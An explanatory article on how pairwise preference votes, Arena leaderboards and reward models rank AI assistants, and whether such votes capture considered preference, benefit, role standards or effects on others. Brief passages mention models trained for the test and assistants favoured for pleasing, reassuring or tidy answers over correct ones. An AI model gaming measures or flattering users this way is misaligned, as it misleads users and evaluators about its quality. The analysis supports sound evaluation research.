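# Do human preference judgements measure what we want from AI assistants?

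## How people's choices between answers become a ranking

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that answers requests in ordinary language. It is built on a language model, a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce text of its own. Companies release new models every few weeks, and they and their customers want to know which ones are better. A common way to find out is to show a person two answers to the same request and ask which is better. Developers also train assistants on these choices, so the choices affect how assistants behave as well as how they rank. Researchers disagree about how well these choices measure what people want from an assistant.

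### The basic terms

The user's request is a *prompt*, and the text the model returns is an *answer*. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks, and researchers score models' answers to them against an answer key or a set rule. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) uses five benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A model's GSM8K score is the share of problems it gets right.

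A *preference judgement*, or vote, is a person's statement that one answer is better than another. The vote is *pairwise* because the person compares two answers, and *blind* if the person does not know which model wrote each answer. If the person favours neither, the vote is a *tie*.

Language models can stand in for people in two ways. Developers train a *reward model* on preference judgements until it can predict which answer people would choose, then use its predictions to train assistants. An *LLM judge* is a large language model (LLM) that compares or grades answers. For instance, Remeli and Hardt gave pairs of answers to gpt-oss-20b, a small model from OpenAI, and asked it which answer it was more confident was correct.

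### One vote on Arena

The best-known collector of blind votes is Arena, a public website that researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and then Arena, and has been a company since 2025. Its founding paper, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), calls the site's basic unit a "battle" between two anonymous models.

Suppose a user wants to write to her landlord about a broken boiler. She enters a prompt in Arena's Battle Mode, and the site shows her answers from two models without naming them. She votes for the answer she prefers, and the site then reveals which model wrote each one. If she sends a follow-up message before voting, the same two models answer it. After a vote, the site draws a new pair for her next message, according to Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026).

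Arena also has a Side by Side mode, in which users pick the two models themselves and see their names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the company keeps these votes for research but leaves them out of the public rankings. It also leaves out any vote that a user casts after the models' names appear.

Arena's leaderboard policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), sets the rules for which models are compared. Every battle includes at least one model that is already open to the public, and at least 20% of battles are between two public models. The rest can include an unreleased model, which its developer tests under a codename. Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, but Arena can raise the chances of new and leading ones. A new model needs at least 1,000 votes before its score goes on the leaderboard. If it collected those votes before its release, Arena labels the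 score "preliminary" until enough new votes come in.

The ranking software uses very little of the landlord letter. LMArena, as the company then called itself, published the code in December 2025. The basic example in that code reads three columns of data: the first model, the second model and the winner. It does not use the prompt or the wording of the answers. A fuller version adds a few measured features, such as length, to adjust for style.

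### From votes to scores

Arena turns the rows into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for experiments with paired comparisons. It gives each competitor a single number, its strength, for which the usual symbol is θ (theta). The probability that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their strengths:

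P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(θB − θA))

Here e is about 2.718. When the strengths are equal, the probability is one half, and it approaches 1 as A's lead grows.

Nobody can observe a strength directly, so the software searches for the strengths that would have made the actual votes most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. If there are only two models and A wins 64 of 100 votes against B, the best-fitting difference in strength is the natural logarithm of 64/36, about 0.58, because the formula returns 64% at that difference. With hundreds of models, the software adjusts all the strengths together until no further change improves the fit.

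Arena then converts the strengths to a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. The chess convention is to multiply each strength by about 174 and add a constant, so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. For two scores RA and RB on that scale, the formula becomes:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((RB − RA)/400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time, since 1 / (1 + 10^(−100/400)) ≈ 1 / 1.562 ≈ 0.64. With a 2-point lead, it should win 50.3% of the time.

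| Lead in points | Predicted wins in 1,000 votes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 500 |
| 2 | 503 |
| 7 | 510 |
| 26 | 537 |
| 100 | 640 |
| 200 | 760 |
| 400 | 909 |

Only differences between scores on the same leaderboard are meaningful. Adding 500 points to every model's score would not change any prediction, so scores from separate leaderboards are not comparable. In late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1822 on Arena's web development leaderboard and 1502 on its general text leaderboard, at slightly different settings. This 320-point difference does not show that the model is better at building web pages than at conversation.

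The formula also predicts results between models that have never been compared. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, then A leads C by 200 and should win 76% of their battles. Arena relies heavily on such predictions. Arena (2026) listed 427 models on its Text leaderboard on 22 November, which makes 90,951 possible pairs, and the board's 9,241,799 votes average only about 100 per pair. Since the site retires old models from battle, many pairs have presumably never been compared directly and are linked only through chains of shared opponents. Some models also appear far more often than others. The fit reweights the votes to correct for this, and according to Arena's policy, the scores stay unbiased however the site draws its pairs.

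News reports often call these numbers "Elo scores", which is slightly wrong. An Elo rating changes a little after every game, so it depends on the order of the games, whereas a Bradley-Terry score is calculated from all the votes at once. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil explain in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (2024) that an Elo-style rating keeps changing, which helps if the competitors or the voters are changing too. A Bradley-Terry score converges on a competitor's true strength if that strength is fixed.

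Ties need separate treatment because the formula allows only two outcomes. A simple remedy is to count each tie as half a win for both models. A model with 47 wins, 34 ties and 19 losses in 100 votes then gets 47 + 17 = 64 points, which gives it a lead of 100 on the Elo-like scale, although users preferred its answer outright less than half the time. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Stoica, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) lists the handling of ties among the key challenges in ranking from paired comparisons, and instead extends the statistical model to predict ties as well.

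### How certain a lead is

Arena estimates each score from a limited number of votes and shows a margin of error beside it, which gives a 95% confidence interval. If Arena collected new votes many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the score that unlimited votes would give. The interval accounts only for chance variation in which users, prompts and pairs came up.

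In early September 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Arena's general board with 1507 ± 5 points, and Claude Opus 4.6 followed with 1505 ± 4. The figures come from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The two ranges overlap almost entirely, so the votes were not good evidence that either model was ahead.

By the end of November the leaders were new. These are the top five in the 30 November issue of IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026):

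| Rank | Model | Score | Interval | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 | 1517–1537 | 4,255 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 | 1515–1525 | 28,856 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1512 | 1504–1520 | 5,611 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1512 | 1506–1518 | 17,102 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1507 | 1501–1513 | 18,959 |

Carbon leads Argon by 7 points, so it should win 51% of their battles. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the margin on that lead is the square root of 10² + 5², or about 11 points. The true lead could then be from −4 to 18 points, and Carbon's true win rate from 49% to 53%. More votes would narrow these ranges, but halving a margin takes roughly four times as many.

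Arena uses the intervals to calculate each model's "rank spread", the best and worst places it could hold. The best place is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose upper limit is higher than the model's lower limit. Using the rounded scores of the ten leading models in the November table, Carbon's spread runs from first to fourth, while Neon, in third place, could be anywhere from first to tenth. Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. Claude Opus 5.5's spread begins at third place, so it counts as tied with Carbon even though its whole interval lies below Carbon's.

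A model's rank can change even when its score barely does. On 23 November, IT之家 listed Claude Fable 5.2 in seventh place and Claude Opus 4.6 in eighth, both with 1503 points. A week later, Fable 5.2 had lost one point and the two had swapped places. Claude Fable 5, the leader in September, had lost only 3 points by the end of November but had dropped to sixth because five newer models had entered above it.

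### Rankings, training and product decisions

Public rankings are the most visible use of preference judgements. Arena's site had collected about 3 million votes by April 2025, and in June 2026 Arena reported more than 82 million, along with 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly users. Those totals cover the whole site, where people also compare images, videos and web pages. The scores above come from the 9.2 million votes on the Text leaderboard.

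Developers also use preference judgements to train assistants, through a reward model. They collect prompts, two answers to each, and a person's choice between the answers. They then train the reward model to take a prompt and an answer and return a number, the reward. This training usually uses the Bradley-Terry formula again, with rewards in place of strengths. If the chosen answer has a reward of 2 and the other a reward of 1, the formula gives that choice a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the choices people made more probable. Each reward applies to one answer to one prompt, so it is more specific than a leaderboard score, which applies to a whole model.

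Next, the assistant produces many new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the assistant towards the kind that score well. No person has to look at these answers, so a limited number of human choices can guide a lot of training. The method also works for other kinds of output. In October 2026 Arena described training image generators on 5 million of its users' votes combined with written criteria. One of them, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on the site's image leaderboard.

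Companies also use people's preferences to make product decisions, such as which version of an assistant to release. One source of these preferences is Arena, where a developer can test several variants of an unreleased model under codenames and receive the results privately. LMArena told its users in 2025 that their preferences had already changed which models get released.

Companies can use simpler signals inside their own products. With a thumbs-up button, users rate a single answer on its own. In an A/B test, a company gives version A of its assistant to one random group of users and version B to another, then compares the groups on some measure, such as the share of answers that get a thumbs-up or the number of people who come back the next day. Suppose that 50,000 people in each group rate one answer each, and that 70% approve under version A and 71% under version B. The margin of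 error on that difference is about 0.6 percentage points, so the company can be fairly confident that version B gets more approval, even though no user in the test has seen both versions.

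## What "what we want" can mean

The A/B test above can show that users approve of version B more often than version A, but not what their approval is evidence of, since people can enjoy an answer that does them no good. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes six goals that people conflate when they say an AI system should do what we want. The system could follow our instructions, our intentions, the preferences our behaviour reveals, the preferences we would have if we were informed, our interests, or our values. Votes on assistants need a slightly different list.

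### Five things a vote might show

On the simplest reading, a vote shows which answer the person likes now. Economists call a preference inferred from someone's behaviour a *revealed preference*.

A *considered preference* is what the person would choose if she knew the relevant facts and had time to reflect. The economist John Harsanyi defends a similar idea, the informed preference, in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*. In his example, drug A would cure Ron's pneumonia, but Ron actually prefers drug B because he wrongly believes it is better. His informed preference is for A. Nobody can observe an informed preference directly, so Harsanyi treats it as a theoretical construct. Researchers could instead ask people later whether they still stand behind a choice, which *Constructive Alignment* (2026) calls reflective endorsement. That is easier to observe, but people's tastes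 also change for reasons unrelated to better information.

A vote might also show which answer benefits the person. Philosophers disagree about what benefit, or *well-being*, consists in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry sorts the theories into three families: hedonist theories (pleasure and the absence of pain), desire theories (getting what one wants) and objective list theories (goods such as friendship or knowledge, whether or not one wants them). Benefit stays close to considered preference on a desire theory but can differ from it on an objective list theory.

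Fourth, the vote may show which answer meets the standards of the assistant's role. People hold accountants and translators to the standards of their work, and pleasing the client is only one of those standards. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI assistants should likewise meet standards that the people affected have agreed on. It suggests that a good assistant admits uncertainty about what the user values, does not pretend to know the best option when a choice is hard, and may refuse to harm someone else.

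Finally, the better answer might be the one that is good for other people, such as the recipient of a letter the assistant drafts. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) asks whether developers should consider only the user or find ways to consider these people too.

### Three cases

Suppose a man who has had a cough for seven weeks asks an assistant if he should worry, and it gives him two answers to choose between. The first is that the cough is the end of a cold and will pass. The second is that it is probably harmless, but he should have a chest X-ray. He is frightened and votes for the first. If he would want the X-ray once he was calm and informed, his vote goes against his considered preference, and probably against his interests.

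But a preference for reassurance is not always a mistake. Another patient already knows she is dying and has decided she wants comfort this evening, not survival statistics. Her vote would look identical to the first patient's in a dataset. Harsanyi would accept her decision as final. He mentions Freud, who refused strong painkillers in his last illness because he preferred to think clearly in pain.

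A programmer asks an AI assistant for a script that sends daily sales figures to her company's accounts team, and she is shown two versions. The short one contains an access key that expires after 30 days, and the longer one renews the key. Both work when she tries them. She votes for the short one, and it stops working the next month. She wanted a working script and judged carefully, but she didn't know the key would expire. If she had needed the script for only one afternoon, the short version would have been the right choice. A good assistant could have given her the short script and told her when the key would expire.

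A man selling a car asks an AI assistant for an advert that hides the car's crash damage. The assistant gives him two answers, a fluent advert for an "accident-free" car and a plainer, honest one. He votes for the false advert, and could do so even after learning every relevant fact and thinking for a week. Gabriel, citing Hume, makes the general point that someone can be fully informed and reason well about means while pursuing any goal, including a harmful one. The false advert may benefit the seller, but it harms the buyer, who has no vote.

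| Sense of "what we want" | Patient with a cough | Programmer | Car seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user likes now | Reassurance | Short script | False advert |
| What the user would choose on reflection | X-ray advice | Longer script | Possibly still the false advert |
| What benefits the user | X-ray advice | Longer script | False advert, if nobody finds out |
| What the assistant's role requires | X-ray advice | Longer script, or a warning | Honest advert |
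| What is good for others | X-ray advice | Longer script | Honest advert |

Better information would correct the patient's vote and the programmer's. It would do nothing for the person who buys the car.

### The argument for ranking by preference

Few people defend preference rankings in so many words, but the case for them needs something like these premises:

1. What we want from an assistant is what its users prefer.
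2. A choice between two answers shows what the user prefers.
3. Combining many choices into one score keeps the information that matters.

If all three are true, the assistant at the top of a fair leaderboard is the one that best gives us what we want. Each has a serious defence, but "prefer" has to mean the same thing throughout.

### Is what we want what users prefer?

The user writing to her landlord knows things that no examiner does, such as how angry she is and whether she hopes to renew the lease. It is also her letter. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes between treating people's judgements as evidence, because of what those people know, and treating them as authority, because of who those people are. If the user has authority over her letter, an assistant should not override her choice merely because an expert would have written it differently. Harsanyi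 similarly holds that when a patient risks addiction to painkillers, the patient's own well-considered judgement settles what is in his interest.

This is the best defence of the premise, and it works well for a person's own affairs. It is weaker for a public ranking, which uses that person's vote to advise strangers. Coyne argues that a lone annotator (someone who judges answers for a developer) has no authority over how a system treats everyone else. A group could gain that authority if its members were a random or representative sample of the population and the developer agreed to be bound by their decisions. Arena's voters are people who choose to visit the site, not a random sample.

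The main objection is that people can prefer what is bad. Gabriel gives three versions. People prefer things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or impatience. They also have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. And their preferences adapt to hardship, so someone who has never had much may ask for little. Similarly, a user who has only dealt with evasive customer-service bots might be delighted with an assistant that is merely polite.

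Economists often measure welfare by how far people get what they prefer, so this objection matters to them too. In *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, Hausman and McPherson (2009) conclude that welfare is not the same thing as satisfied preferences, because false beliefs can lead even self-interested people to prefer what is worse for them. They still hold that when people are concerned with their own interests and judge them reasonably well, their preferences are reliable evidence of what is good for them. Unlike the programmer on the day she voted, the car seller was in a position to judge well, so his vote is decent evidence of what is good for him.

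A defender can replace "prefer" with "would prefer on reflection". This makes the premise much more plausible, at least where nobody else is affected. But it makes the next premise more demanding, because a quick vote then has to reveal a considered preference.

### Does a choice show what the user prefers?

People can often recognise a good answer without being able to write down what makes it good, and a choice between two answers draws on that ability. It is also a concrete act that anyone can record. Voters make mistakes, but statisticians can allow for mistakes by assuming that people choose the option they value more most of the time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the usual version, called Boltzmann rationality. It is the Bradley-Terry formula with the values that a person places on the two answers, U(A) and U(B), in place of strengths, and with one extra number, β (beta):

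P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(U(A) − U(B))))

The extra number, β, measures how consistently the person's choices follow those values. When β is zero the choice is random, and when it is large the person almost always picks the answer they value more. The leaderboard formula can therefore also serve as a theory of how people choose.

The theory has two weaknesses. A 73% share for A fits a difference in value of 1 with β at 1 and a difference of 2 with β at 0.5 equally well, so the votes alone cannot distinguish a small preference judged carefully from a larger one judged carelessly. More seriously, the formula treats every error as random. If most frightened patients choose the reassuring answer, the best fit assigns that answer the higher value, and collecting more votes makes the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

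People may also have had no preference before they were asked. Political scientists have known since the 1960s that people answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, and that their answers can change almost at random a few months later. Psychologists have found that people sometimes choose option A over option B but rate B higher. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problems in the kind of data developers use for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual name for training with a reward model.

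Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs in PRISM, a public dataset of ratings, in which one person had rated two very similar exchanges. The ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 pairs (20%). In 44 of those, the prompt and the answer were exactly the same. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 as *non-attitudes*, meaning that the person had no real preference to report. They classed another 14 as *constructed preferences*, which people put together on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. One person gave a neutral reply about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, and could reasonably have seen it as balanced or as evasive.

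This evidence is weaker against votes than it looks. The 44 cases came from pairs selected for being inconsistent, so they do not show how common non-attitudes are. They are also ratings of single answers, and a person may be unsure whether a greeting deserves 10 or 100 but still easily prefer it to a rude one. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences where one answer is clearly better. The problem is likely to be worst when two answers are about equally good and when the question is about values.

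Even a stable choice does not show why someone made it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a *thin* concept, since it records that one option is better without recording in what way. Words such as "helpful" are thicker, but people interpret them differently. One voter may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, comforting. Each could repeat their own votes perfectly, so a consistency check would not detect the difference.

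Voters may not always report their own liking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that developers often ask annotators about the assistant's role, such as how well an answer follows instructions or how truthful it is. A voter on Arena may apply the same standards without being asked, and choose the dull answer because she thinks it is correct. Some votes could therefore measure more than momentary liking. But in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) consider it risky to assume that what users prefer in the moment will benefit them over time.

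### Does one score keep the information that matters?

Combining judgements tends to cancel out independent errors, but this helps only if each voter is more likely than not to choose the better answer. If each of 101 independent voters has a 60% chance of choosing it, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If a shared misunderstanding lowers each voter's chance to 40%, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time.

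Harsanyi also supplied a deeper argument for adding up preferences, in a theorem that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues restate. Suppose that everyone's preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice under risk, and so do those of whoever decides for the group. Suppose too that everyone shares the same beliefs about the facts, and that the group's decision never goes against a unanimous preference. Then the group must rank outcomes by a weighted sum:

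U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Here Uᵢ(x) is the value of outcome x to person i, and wᵢ is that person's weight. Harsanyi argued that the weights should be equal, because a fair judge would imagine having an equal chance of being anyone.

The theorem is a respectable argument for using a single number, but not for using the one on a leaderboard. Its number is the sum of how much each outcome is worth to each person, whereas a vote records only which option someone prefers. Suppose 100 users compare two assistants, A and B. Sixty find A slightly better, by 1 unit each. The other 40 get bad advice from A that leaves them 5 units worse off each. A wins 60% of the votes and leads by about 70 points on the Elo-like scale, although choosing A over B leaves the group 140 units worse off. Harsanyi also thought that ethics should count people's informed preferences, so he would not have accepted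 raw votes as the input.

Sen and Williams (1982), in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, object to adding up welfare because the total leaves out who gains, who loses and how unequal the result is. They say this treats people like individual petrol tanks in a study of national fuel consumption. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that, for judgements about harm, developers could give priority to the people whom the harm most directly affects. Someone would have to decide who those people are, which can't be determined from the votes.

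### Kinds of validity

Researchers who design psychological tests have terms for these problems. A *construct* is the quality a test is supposed to measure, such as anxiety or reading ability. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measurement captures that quality. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), psychologists at first considered a test valid for whatever it predicted. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced construct validity for qualities that have no single outcome to check against, and Samuel Messick later treated the other kinds of validity as parts of it.

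In this tradition, validity is a property of how scores are interpreted, not of the test itself. An Arena score could be valid as a measure of which answers the site's visitors like, but not of which assistant gives safer medical advice. Messick named two main threats to validity. In *construct under-representation*, the test leaves out part of the quality it is meant to measure, as when voters choose a script without waiting a month to see how well it works. In *construct-irrelevant variance*, something other than that quality affects the scores, such as an attractive layout.

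*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies the standard types of validity to AI. *Content validity* concerns whether a test covers the whole quality or only the part that is easy to measure. *Criterion validity* is agreement with an outside standard, such as performance in real use. *Convergent validity* is agreement with other measures of the same quality, and *discriminant validity* is a lack of correlation with measures of unrelated qualities.

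Criterion validity is the most persuasive kind when a good standard exists, but often none does. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) leaves it out of a review of AI evaluations for that reason. Someone judging which of two condolence letters is better has no such standard either.

### Testing answers that have no known true value

Economists have worked on this problem for decades. A clean river has no market price, so they use *stated-preference* surveys, which ask people whether they would vote for a cleaner river at a given cost in tax. Nobody knows the true value, but economists can check whether the answers fit the pattern expected of a real valuation. Fewer people should vote yes as the tax rises, and people should value a larger improvement at least as much as a smaller one it includes, which is called a *scope test*. Both checks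 assess *theoretical validity*, which economists treat as part of construct validity.

Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, gave a published survey on river quality to six language models. Each model advised an imaginary household of four on whether to vote for a policy, at ten tax levels from $20 to $3,000 a year. At an income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended yes in all 600 of its first-round votes, at every tax level. GPT-4o mini recommended yes 87% of the time at $3,000, while Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest models in the study, fell to 0% and 8%. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to the tax level in some scenarios, but in five of eight comparisons their recommendations put a lower value on improvements to a whole region than on the same improvements to one small part of it.

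Alexander and Kling also checked convergent validity by asking Haiku for the most a household should pay. Its typical answers ran from $575 to $1,650, although it had endorsed a $3,000 tax for a household with a lower income. The two newest models passed every theoretical test that could be scored, yet their valuations averaged about four and six times those of the people who took the original survey. Alexander and Kling note that passing the tests shows that answers are coherent, not that they are correct.

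They tested models and not human voters, but researchers could put votes on assistants through much the same checks:

| Kind of validity | What it would require of votes |
|---|---|
| Content | The prompts, voters and length of use resemble those that the ranking is supposed to inform |
| Criterion | Votes predict an outcome that matters, such as whether code still runs next month |
| Convergent | Blind votes, single ratings and longer interviews put assistants in a similar order |
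| Discriminant | Votes do not simply follow an unrelated quality, such as length |
| Theoretical | Adding an error costs an answer votes, and swapping the two answers' positions changes nothing |

Researchers could easily run a version of the price test. They could take a correct answer, make copies with one, two or four serious errors, and have people compare each copy with the original. The share of votes for the faulty copy should fall as the number of errors rises. If the share stayed near half, the votes would not be measuring accuracy on that kind of question, even if the voters were perfectly consistent, as Haiku was in its answers.

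Economists also ask whether respondents have a reason to answer truthfully and whether they believe that their answers matter. Blind voting helps with truthfulness, because a fan of one company cannot easily tell which answer is that company's. It is more doubtful that voters believe their answers matter, since a visitor who votes carelessly on Arena loses nothing, whereas the programmer who chooses carelessly has to repair her script.

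The right standard for checking the votes depends on what they are supposed to show. If they are meant to show considered preferences, researchers could explain the relevant facts to the same voters, wait a day and ask them to choose again. If they are meant to show benefit, researchers could check later on the patient's health or whether the programmer's script works. To test whether the votes reflect what an assistant's role requires, they could compare them with the judgements of experienced doctors or engineers. These checks would still leave out the interests of the person who buys the damaged car, so researchers would have to ask the buyer as well.

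## The case that preference captures what benchmarks miss

Asking voters again a day later, or checking on a patient's health, takes time and money. A benchmark is far cheaper because a program can compare thousands of answers with an answer key in minutes. Supporters of preference judgements argue that much of what people want from an assistant cannot be checked against an answer key.

### Requests without an answer key

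Nobody could write an answer key for the letter to the landlord, since thousands of different letters would do. A researcher could instead check, for example, that the letter mentions the boiler, proposes a repair date and stays under 200 words, but a rude or confusing letter could still pass. Requests of this kind are common. *Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites company reports that writing makes up more than 40% of language model use.

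The tenant also knows what she meant. If she asks for a "firmer" version, she may want to sound confident or to threaten legal action, and a grader who sees only the prompt has to guess. On Arena, the person who wrote the prompt also votes, so she can judge each answer by her own purpose. This advantage disappears when a visitor types a riddle just to compare two models.

Fit, clarity, tact and usefulness are more than matters of taste, because an answer that lacks them can fail. A letter asking a landlord for a repair is a bad letter if it offends him and he delays the work, however good its grammar. An explanation of fractions is no use to a ten-year-old who cannot follow it, even if every step is right. A parent can see which of two explanations her child would understand, even when both reach the same number and would get the same mark against an answer key.

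Live prompts are also less likely than benchmark questions to have appeared in a model's training data. Benchmark questions stay the same, so they can leak into that data, and a model that has seen the answers scores better than it should. Users write new prompts every day, and those prompts change as people find new uses for assistants.

### Benchmark scores are proxies too

Benchmark accuracy, too, is a proxy for what people want from an assistant. Hardly anyone wants an assistant for its share of correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems. That share is evidence of other abilities, such as helping with a household budget, and the evidence can mislead. Messick's threats to validity therefore apply to benchmarks as much as to votes.

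*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons why benchmark scores can overstate a model's usefulness. Designers often calibrate a benchmark to show progress over earlier AI systems, not to compare AI with people. They tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade. And developers sometimes train models for the test, as schools prepare students for the SAT. So when preference votes and a benchmark disagree, the disagreement alone does not show which is wrong.

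Votes also have faults. For example, voters may favour long or neatly formatted answers and can miss factual errors. To be worth collecting, votes should roughly agree with answer keys where keys exist and add information where they don't. Psychologists call this added information *incremental validity*, meaning how much a new measure improves on the predictions of existing ones.

### Two early comparisons

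The best early evidence that benchmarks were missing something came from InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. They started from GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to continue text. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's answers, and the researchers trained InstructGPT on both. When contractors compared the two models' answers to prompts from OpenAI's customers, they preferred InstructGPT's 85% of the time. They even preferred a small version of InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size.

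The researchers also trained one copy of GPT-3 on FLAN and another on T0, two large collections of benchmark tasks rewritten as instructions. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model in 78% of comparisons and to the T0 model in 79%. Ouyang and colleagues point out that these collections are mostly tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up only about 18% of customers' prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Preference training also lowered the model's scores on several benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation, although the researchers recovered much of the loss by mixing ordinary text into the training.

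InstructGPT may have simply learned the tastes of the contractors who judged it. To test this, the researchers recruited other contractors who had produced none of the training data, and this second group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. This suggests that the preference did not depend on individual quirks, but it could still reflect tastes that paid contractors share with each other and not with customers.

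Two years later, *Chatbot Arena* let users judge the answers themselves. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, who ran it, sorted the prompts into 600 topics and found that the largest held only about 1% of them. Fixed tests of the time probably couldn't match that variety.

Chatbot Arena also compared users' votes with expert judgements. For two samples of 160 battles, each between GPT-4 Turbo and a weaker model, graduate students judged the same answers without knowing which models wrote them, using search engines to check facts. Users agreed with the experts 72% to 83% of the time, which is fairly close to the 79% to 90% agreement between experts. However, GPT-4 Turbo was clearly stronger than its opponent in both samples, and agreement is harder to reach when two answers are nearly equal in quality.

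### Ranking by accuracy without an answer key

Remeli and Hardt examined a narrower question in more detail, whether choices between pairs of answers can reproduce a ranking by accuracy. In addition to GSM8K, they used MMLU-Pro (hard questions in many subjects), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), SimpleQA (short factual questions) and BIG-Bench Hard (a mixture of reasoning tasks). They removed the options from multiple-choice benchmarks so that each model had to write its own answer.

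They then drew random pairs of answers to the same question, and an LLM judge with no answer key chose the one it thought more likely to be correct. Remeli and Hardt fitted Bradley-Terry scores to these choices and compared the resulting order with the order by accuracy. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge, the two orders were close on four of the five benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Models ranked | Judge's choices, approx. | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
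|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12 | 30,000 | 4 of 66 (6%) |
| GSM8K | 27 | 100,000 | 26 of 351 (7%) |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 13 | 115,000 | 6 of 78 (8%) |
| GPQA Diamond | 10 | 5,000 | 4 of 45 (9%) |
| SimpleQA | 11 | 10,000 | about 11 of 55 (20%) |

A random order would get about half the pairs wrong. Even the SimpleQA result is better than it looks, because gpt-oss-20b could answer only 4.9% of those questions itself. When Remeli and Hardt had the model mark each answer separately as right or wrong, the resulting ranking got 38% of the pairs wrong, nearly twice as many as in the SimpleQA result.

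A poor judge can produce a decent ranking for the same reason that a majority vote is usually right even when each voter is only slightly reliable. If a judge picks the more accurate model's answer 55% of the time, that model has about a one in a thousand chance of winning 500 or fewer of 1,000 independent comparisons.

Extra comparisons do not help when the judge doesn't tend to pick the better answer. Microsoft's phi-4 answered about as few SimpleQA questions correctly as gpt-oss-20b, and its choices put 42% of the pairs in the wrong order, barely better than chance. OpenAI's o3 could answer 59% of the questions, and its choices put only 9% of the pairs in the wrong order. A person who votes on a question outside her knowledge may judge more like phi-4 than like o3.

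#### Pairs that are both right or both wrong

In more than half of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong, so correctness could not settle the choice. The more accurate model still tended to win these comparisons. When Remeli and Hardt fitted the ranking to them alone, it put only 16% of the model pairs in the wrong order on average, compared with 10% when they used all the comparisons.

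Part of the reason was a fault that Remeli and Hardt call *echo*. Some models keep going after their final answer, repeating it or inventing further questions and answers. Echo was common among less accurate models. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, echoed in 98% of its BIG-Bench Hard answers, while GPT-4o never did.

To test whether echo caused the judge's choices, they took 500 pairs in which neither answer had any echo. The judge, o3, chose answer A in 65% of them. That share fell to 29% when they added repetition to answer A and rose to 81% when they added it to answer B instead. In the 108 pairs where exactly one answer was correct, the repetition made no clear difference.

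This finding gives some support to the case for preference. An answer that rambles on after the solution is worse to read, and an accuracy score does not measure that. A judge who notices such untidiness is detecting a real flaw as well as a clue to accuracy. But the clue works only while less accurate models also write less tidily. Today's leading assistants all write tidily, and a developer could train a weak model to stop on time without making it more accurate.

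#### What the result supports

Remeli and Hardt give good evidence that ranking by paired choices can recover accuracy, but their evidence is much less informative about human votes. The judges were language models instructed to look for the correct answer, whereas a visitor to Arena may vote for whatever she likes. Every question also had a right answer, unlike a request for a letter. Remeli and Hardt accept that their result may not extend to open-ended requests or to models trained to win comparisons.

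The models were also easier to tell apart than those at the top of a public leaderboard. They ranged from tiny open models to Claude Opus 4, and Remeli and Hardt dropped some so that any two differed in accuracy by at least one percentage point. Dropping them made little difference on GSM8K, where a ranking of 41 models agreed with accuracy almost as well as the ranking of 27. Still, ordering such a varied set of models is much easier than separating Gemini 4 Carbon from Gemini 4 Argon.

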